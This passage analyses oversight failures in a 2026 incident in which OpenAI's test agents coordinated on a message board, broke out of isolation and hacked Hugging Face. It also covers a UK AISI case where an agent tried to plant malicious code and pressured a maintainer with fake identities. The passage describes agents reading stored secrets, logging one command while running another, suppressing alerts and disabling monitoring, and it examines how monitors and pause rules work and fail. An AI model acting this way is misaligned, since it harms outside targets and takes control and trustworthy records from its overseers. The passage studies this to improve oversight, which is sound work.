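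METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how agents behaved while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

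Most of the following timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | Signal | What people did | Where the oversight chain failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team saw both, but OpenAI reports no stop | Somewhere between noticing and deciding |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop | Decision |
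| 5 July | An alert after agents' activity had crashed an internal service | Responders took the service offline and replaced it | The stop did not last |
| 7 July | None reported | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | Understanding |
| 8–13 July | None reported | OpenAI reports no intervention | Signal |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to internal accounts | Responders traced it to the test and began stopping the runs | Too late for Hugging Face |

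The oversight chain describes one overseer, but at OpenAI the people who noticed the problem were not the people who could act on it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance. But an internal team had seen agents using one in May, and the responders on 27 June had connected the scanning to one. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried to tell these leaders.

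The decision on 27 June is the hardest to judge. The alert worked, and the on-call staff investigated and correctly traced the activity to a hacking test. An ideal overseer would then have stopped the run, but a competent one might have let it continue because a hacking test should look like hacking, much as the engineer in the database case could mistake a disaster for a successful clean-up. The on-call staff also seem to have decided without knowing the most alarming fact, which was that the agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the evening before. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

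Judging whether the staff could have discovered it requires the overseer's records, and OpenAI has published very few of those. It doesn't say how long the staff spent on the alert or how many other alerts they had that day. The word "advised" leaves open whether they could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI's table of key events has about 70 entries, many of which record an agent's action to the minute, but only five describe an alert or something that responders did. The table omits the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the resumption on 7 July.

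Responders opened an incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC), blocked the route to administrator access that they knew about, and had a replacement service running by 01:16 the next morning. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, only about three hours after the earliest runs that METR examined had started. The responders had repaired a flaw in the software, but the leaders still didn't know that the agents were working together. A stop therefore has to last until somebody understands the failure well enough to restart safely.

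Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. That was three days after they regained internet access, about two weeks after the decision on 27 June, and more than six weeks after the sighting in May. The engineer in the database case had 30 minutes, whereas OpenAI's staff had far more time than they needed. Reacting faster to the early signals would therefore have made little difference unless the staff had also reacted differently.

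Halting training in May might also have helped by changing how the model behind most of the attack behaved in July. OpenAI reports that this model was trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs. A re-enactment could test the effect of halting training only by training the model again.

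According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI traced the attack to its test only days later. Many of the agents were already gone when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. A large share of those on the message board had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some external process probably killed them but doesn't know what it was. This makes it harder to estimate how much damage a quicker overseer would have prevented, because the unexplained event may already have prevented some of it.

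The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The alert could limit the harm to OpenAI, but it came six days too late to help Hugging Face.

Leaving out the ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved might also have prevented the attack, even with no overseer on call. There are 198 such tasks out of 898, and some may be impossible. OpenAI found that they made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. As in the Tempe crash, a high probability that one safeguard would have prevented the failure doesn't imply a low probability for another.

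### What a replay can show

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, and looks for signs of misconduct such as deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI makes the claim in one sentence and doesn't explain how it knows. The obvious way to check would be to replay the incident by running the monitor over the stored records to see when it first raises an alarm.

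Replays use a real failure and cost little, and analysts can repeat them with every new version of a monitor. Up to the first alarm, the records show what the agents did, so analysts don't have to guess.

The claim is also plausible. By the morning of 9 July, nearly two days before the breach, 76 agents had posted on the main message board, according to METR. Even if a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each agent, it would have had a 98% chance of flagging at least one, provided that its misses were independent. But the number of agents makes the incident an easy test, because the same monitor would have only a 5% chance of catching an agent that misbehaved alone.

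The monitor's developers may also have benefited from hindsight. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. It says that hindsight helped it find more of this kind of behaviour in its reviews of old records. If engineers adjust a monitor until it catches a particular incident, its success on that incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. A fairer replay would finalise the monitor's settings first and then use incidents that its developers had never seen.

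Replaying one incident also does not measure the false-alarm rate. For example, OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' output in this test as unsafe. But the test asks agents to hack, so the same safeguards would presumably have flagged an agent that did exactly as it was told. This is why OpenAI switches them off for such tests.

The monitor that reads chains of thought may be much more selective, but OpenAI gives no figure. METR says the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 200, the security team would have received about 100 false pages. At half an hour each, a single team would have needed 50 hours to check them, and the real page would have been somewhere in the queue.

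Another limitation is that the monitor in a replay runs only after the agents have finished, so they can't interfere with it, as real agents may be able to. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports a statement by the state's attorney general that OpenAI had disclosed such a case in early October, in which agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

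The stored records may also be wrong. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had made the system record one command while running another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both could be right if the monitors use different records from the ones METR received, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. This problem may not matter much for this replay, because the alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments. The agents discussed them openly in their reasoning, and didn't seem interested in falsifying that reasoning.

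The biggest uncertainty is whether responders would have stopped the runs after being paged, and kept them stopped for long enough. They would have had time to act, because the page would have come more than a day before the breach. Even at the pace of 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs with more than 18 hours to spare. But on 27 June, people received an alert and let the run continue. On 5 July, they intervened, and the evaluations resumed two days later. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there was a 0.6 probability that responders would pause the runs and, if they did, a 0.7 probability that they would keep them paused until it was safe. Even a perfectly reliable page would then have given only a 42% chance of preventing the breach. Replaying the monitor can't show what the real probabilities are.

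In July 2026, OpenAI also used a kind of replay in which the model acts again, rather than one based on a fixed record. It put a model back into a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This method can show what an agent does after a safeguard steps in. But the model was again known to misbehave in the situations chosen, so the test could not measure how often the safeguards would interrupt harmless work.

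The severity ratings also need some caution, because outcome bias may make raters lenient when they know that nothing came of an action. In one of the missed cases, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. This may well have been minor, but the network scanning on 27 June must also have seemed minor to the people who let the run continue.

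OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways to evaluate the company's monitors, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Audits of ordinary traffic could supply the missing false-alarm rate, and simulated attacks could cover failures that have not happened yet. Testing the human overseers would require showing some of the simulated attacks to staff who believe the attacks are real.

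### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI has introduced new rules to address the human part of the problem. When a chain-of-thought monitor flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

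If everyone kept to these limits, a pause would begin within an hour of the monitor raising the problem. On 19 July, it would have begun by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. Faster action could therefore have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems. It would have mattered less for Hugging Face, where staff had weeks to act on the early signals.

The more important change is that, under the new rules, on-call staff who are unsure would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. This helps with the decision step of the chain.

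Whether a responder escalates an alert depends largely on what counts as a false positive. The alert on 27 June correctly identified agents scanning the network, but the scanning could be explained by the approved hacking test they were taking part in. A tired responder today could close the same alert as a false positive in good faith. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever the explanation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. If the list is clear enough, responders will no longer have to decide whether a message board warrants escalation.

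It is also unclear how many alerts the rules cover. OpenAI describes the rules as part of its system for monitoring chains of thought, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a separate cybersecurity tool. The first 30 minutes are counted only from when the monitor flags the activity, so staff can meet every deadline even if an agent has already misbehaved for three days.

OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page quickly. This would help if an engineer sleeps through the alert, but not if the engineer answers within a minute and wrongly says that everything is fine.

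OpenAI could test the rules with unannounced alerts that come with a believable innocent explanation, as the 27 June alert did. Some should arrive at night or at the weekend. Testers would record whether staff paused the activity and measure the time from the agent's first simulated offence until the last affected run stopped. If staff paused 24 of 30 such tests within the limit, the success rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%.

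The tests should include harmless alerts too, because if a team paused everything, researchers would soon pressure it to stop interrupting them. For this reason, a test a month after the attack would probably give a better result than one a year later, when the staff had dealt with hundreds of false alarms.

For further evidence, a second team could review a random sample of real pages that responders had closed as false positives, without knowing what happened afterwards. If the reviewers would have paused the agent in a third of these cases, the company would know that its staff were interpreting the rule too loosely, even if none had yet led to harm.

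### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the incident at its offices. They spent six days there over three visits and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

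These are good records for studying agents, and the investigators used them to answer seven agreed questions about the agents' conduct and the test. But METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out whether the safeguards were effective, whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well and whether its planned remedies would work. The earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. METR mentions two of the human decisions in the timeline, the takedown on 5 July and the approval to restart on 7 July, but didn't assess whether either was reasonable. Its report therefore provides independent evidence about what there was to notice, but no independent finding about whether anybody should have noticed it.

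The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that had carried out most of the attack. At first, they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this sample's limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators revised their report substantially each time they returned. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have published a less accurate report and might not have known what was wrong with it.

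To check how complete the larger set was, the reviewers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Reviewers of other incidents could use the same method. For example, if an overseer's alerts are stored in two places, reviewers could sample alerts from one and count how many also appear in the other.

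No human could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR says the analysis agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. It saw no sign that they had lied but could not rule it out. Investigators could reduce this risk by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model.

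OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but it was under a pressure that air accident investigators don't face, since they don't depend on airlines to invite them back.

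California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a much harsher critic of how OpenAI shares information, though his complaint concerns the state's own inquiry rather than METR's terms. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, accuses OpenAI of obstructing that inquiry. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more, so the on-call records from 27 June may become public if the case goes far enough.

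### Foreseeability in the California lawsuit

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation of an unfair competition law.

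The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state still has to prove these allegations.

Ignoring a warning sign and missing one are failures at different steps of the chain. The people who assessed the alert on 27 June had not missed it, whereas OpenAI's own account mentions no alert between 8 and 13 July. A court may not need to distinguish the two failures, but a company that wants to prevent the next attack does, because a better monitor would help only with missed signs.

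Foreseeability is different from preventability. OpenAI could have foreseen that some agents would eventually escape from a weak test environment, even if no on-call engineer had a realistic chance of stopping this escape. If so, the responsibility would lie with the people who designed and approved the tests. The lawsuit fits this view reasonably well, since it names OpenAI's foundation and its company as defendants rather than the staff who answered the alerts.

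The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the filing says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI about the attack. To judge preventability, it would be more useful to know how many of the incidents someone stopped before they caused harm, what alerted that person and how long it took to stop the agent than to know the total. If OpenAI or the court released this information, it would be some of the best evidence available on human oversight.

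The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own tool raised the alert on 19 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding that company's credentials among the agents' files. The accounts therefore differ on whether OpenAI's alarms failed completely or one worked, but late.

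Boone quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not unusual, but it is a weaker answer on foreseeability, because a problem that every major lab has identified should be easier to foresee.

The judge will know the outcome, so hindsight bias is a risk in court too. OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The best protection against this bias would be documents written at the time. If an employee warned in a message from May or June that the agents might attack another company, the judge won't have to reconstruct what OpenAI could have foreseen.

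### A successful catch at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

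The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. The team responsible for the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines.

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity before the alert that led to the final stop | About 11 days, counting from 8 July | Up to about 3 days |
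| Response to that alert | Began stopping runs after more than 5.5 hours | Had stopped all runs within an hour |
| Who protected the outside target | Hugging Face, after agents had broken in | The maintainer, before accepting the code |

AISI's response was clearly faster, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because AISI had 122 runs to handle and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The hour was also only the last part of AISI's delay. If the maintainer had accepted the code on 26 July, the code could have been in use for two days before AISI received any signal. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, which could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier.

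The maintainer was not one of AISI's overseers and had never agreed to supervise the agent, but was in an unusually good position to stop it. The proposed code could not enter the project without approval, reviewing such proposals is part of a maintainer's job, and there was no deadline. Doing nothing would also have kept the code out, whereas in the database case doing nothing loses the records.

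SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and that the agent then used a false identity to try to discredit the student. We don't know whether the maintainer would have refused the code without the warning. If not, catching the malicious code depended on a student happening to look at the project in time.

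The maintainer's refusal shows that people can stop this kind of attack under favourable conditions, but it is very little evidence of how often they would. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but the maintainer was reviewing a stranger's code and so had more reason to be suspicious than someone approving the fiftieth request from their own assistant.

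Agents can also try again. After the challenge to its code, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. If an agent approached ten maintainers, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing such code, the chance that all ten would refuse would be only 35%. Repeated attempts on one maintainer would probably work less well, because someone who has just caught one fake contributor will be suspicious of the next.

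AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and it doesn't treat the catch as proof that its arrangements were adequate. It plans to add monitoring that can block actions during a test and to restrict internet access, both of which would make the outcome depend less on whether a stranger is paying attention.

Researchers could find out how lucky AISI was by showing a harmless copy of the proposed code to other maintainers during their normal work, with the student's warning included half the time. The maintainers would have agreed beforehand to occasional tests. Including some genuine contributions from strangers would show how many maintainers refuse everything. In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and that they were still discussing its scope. If the review covers people this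 time, the investigators should ask the maintainer and the student soon what first made them suspicious.
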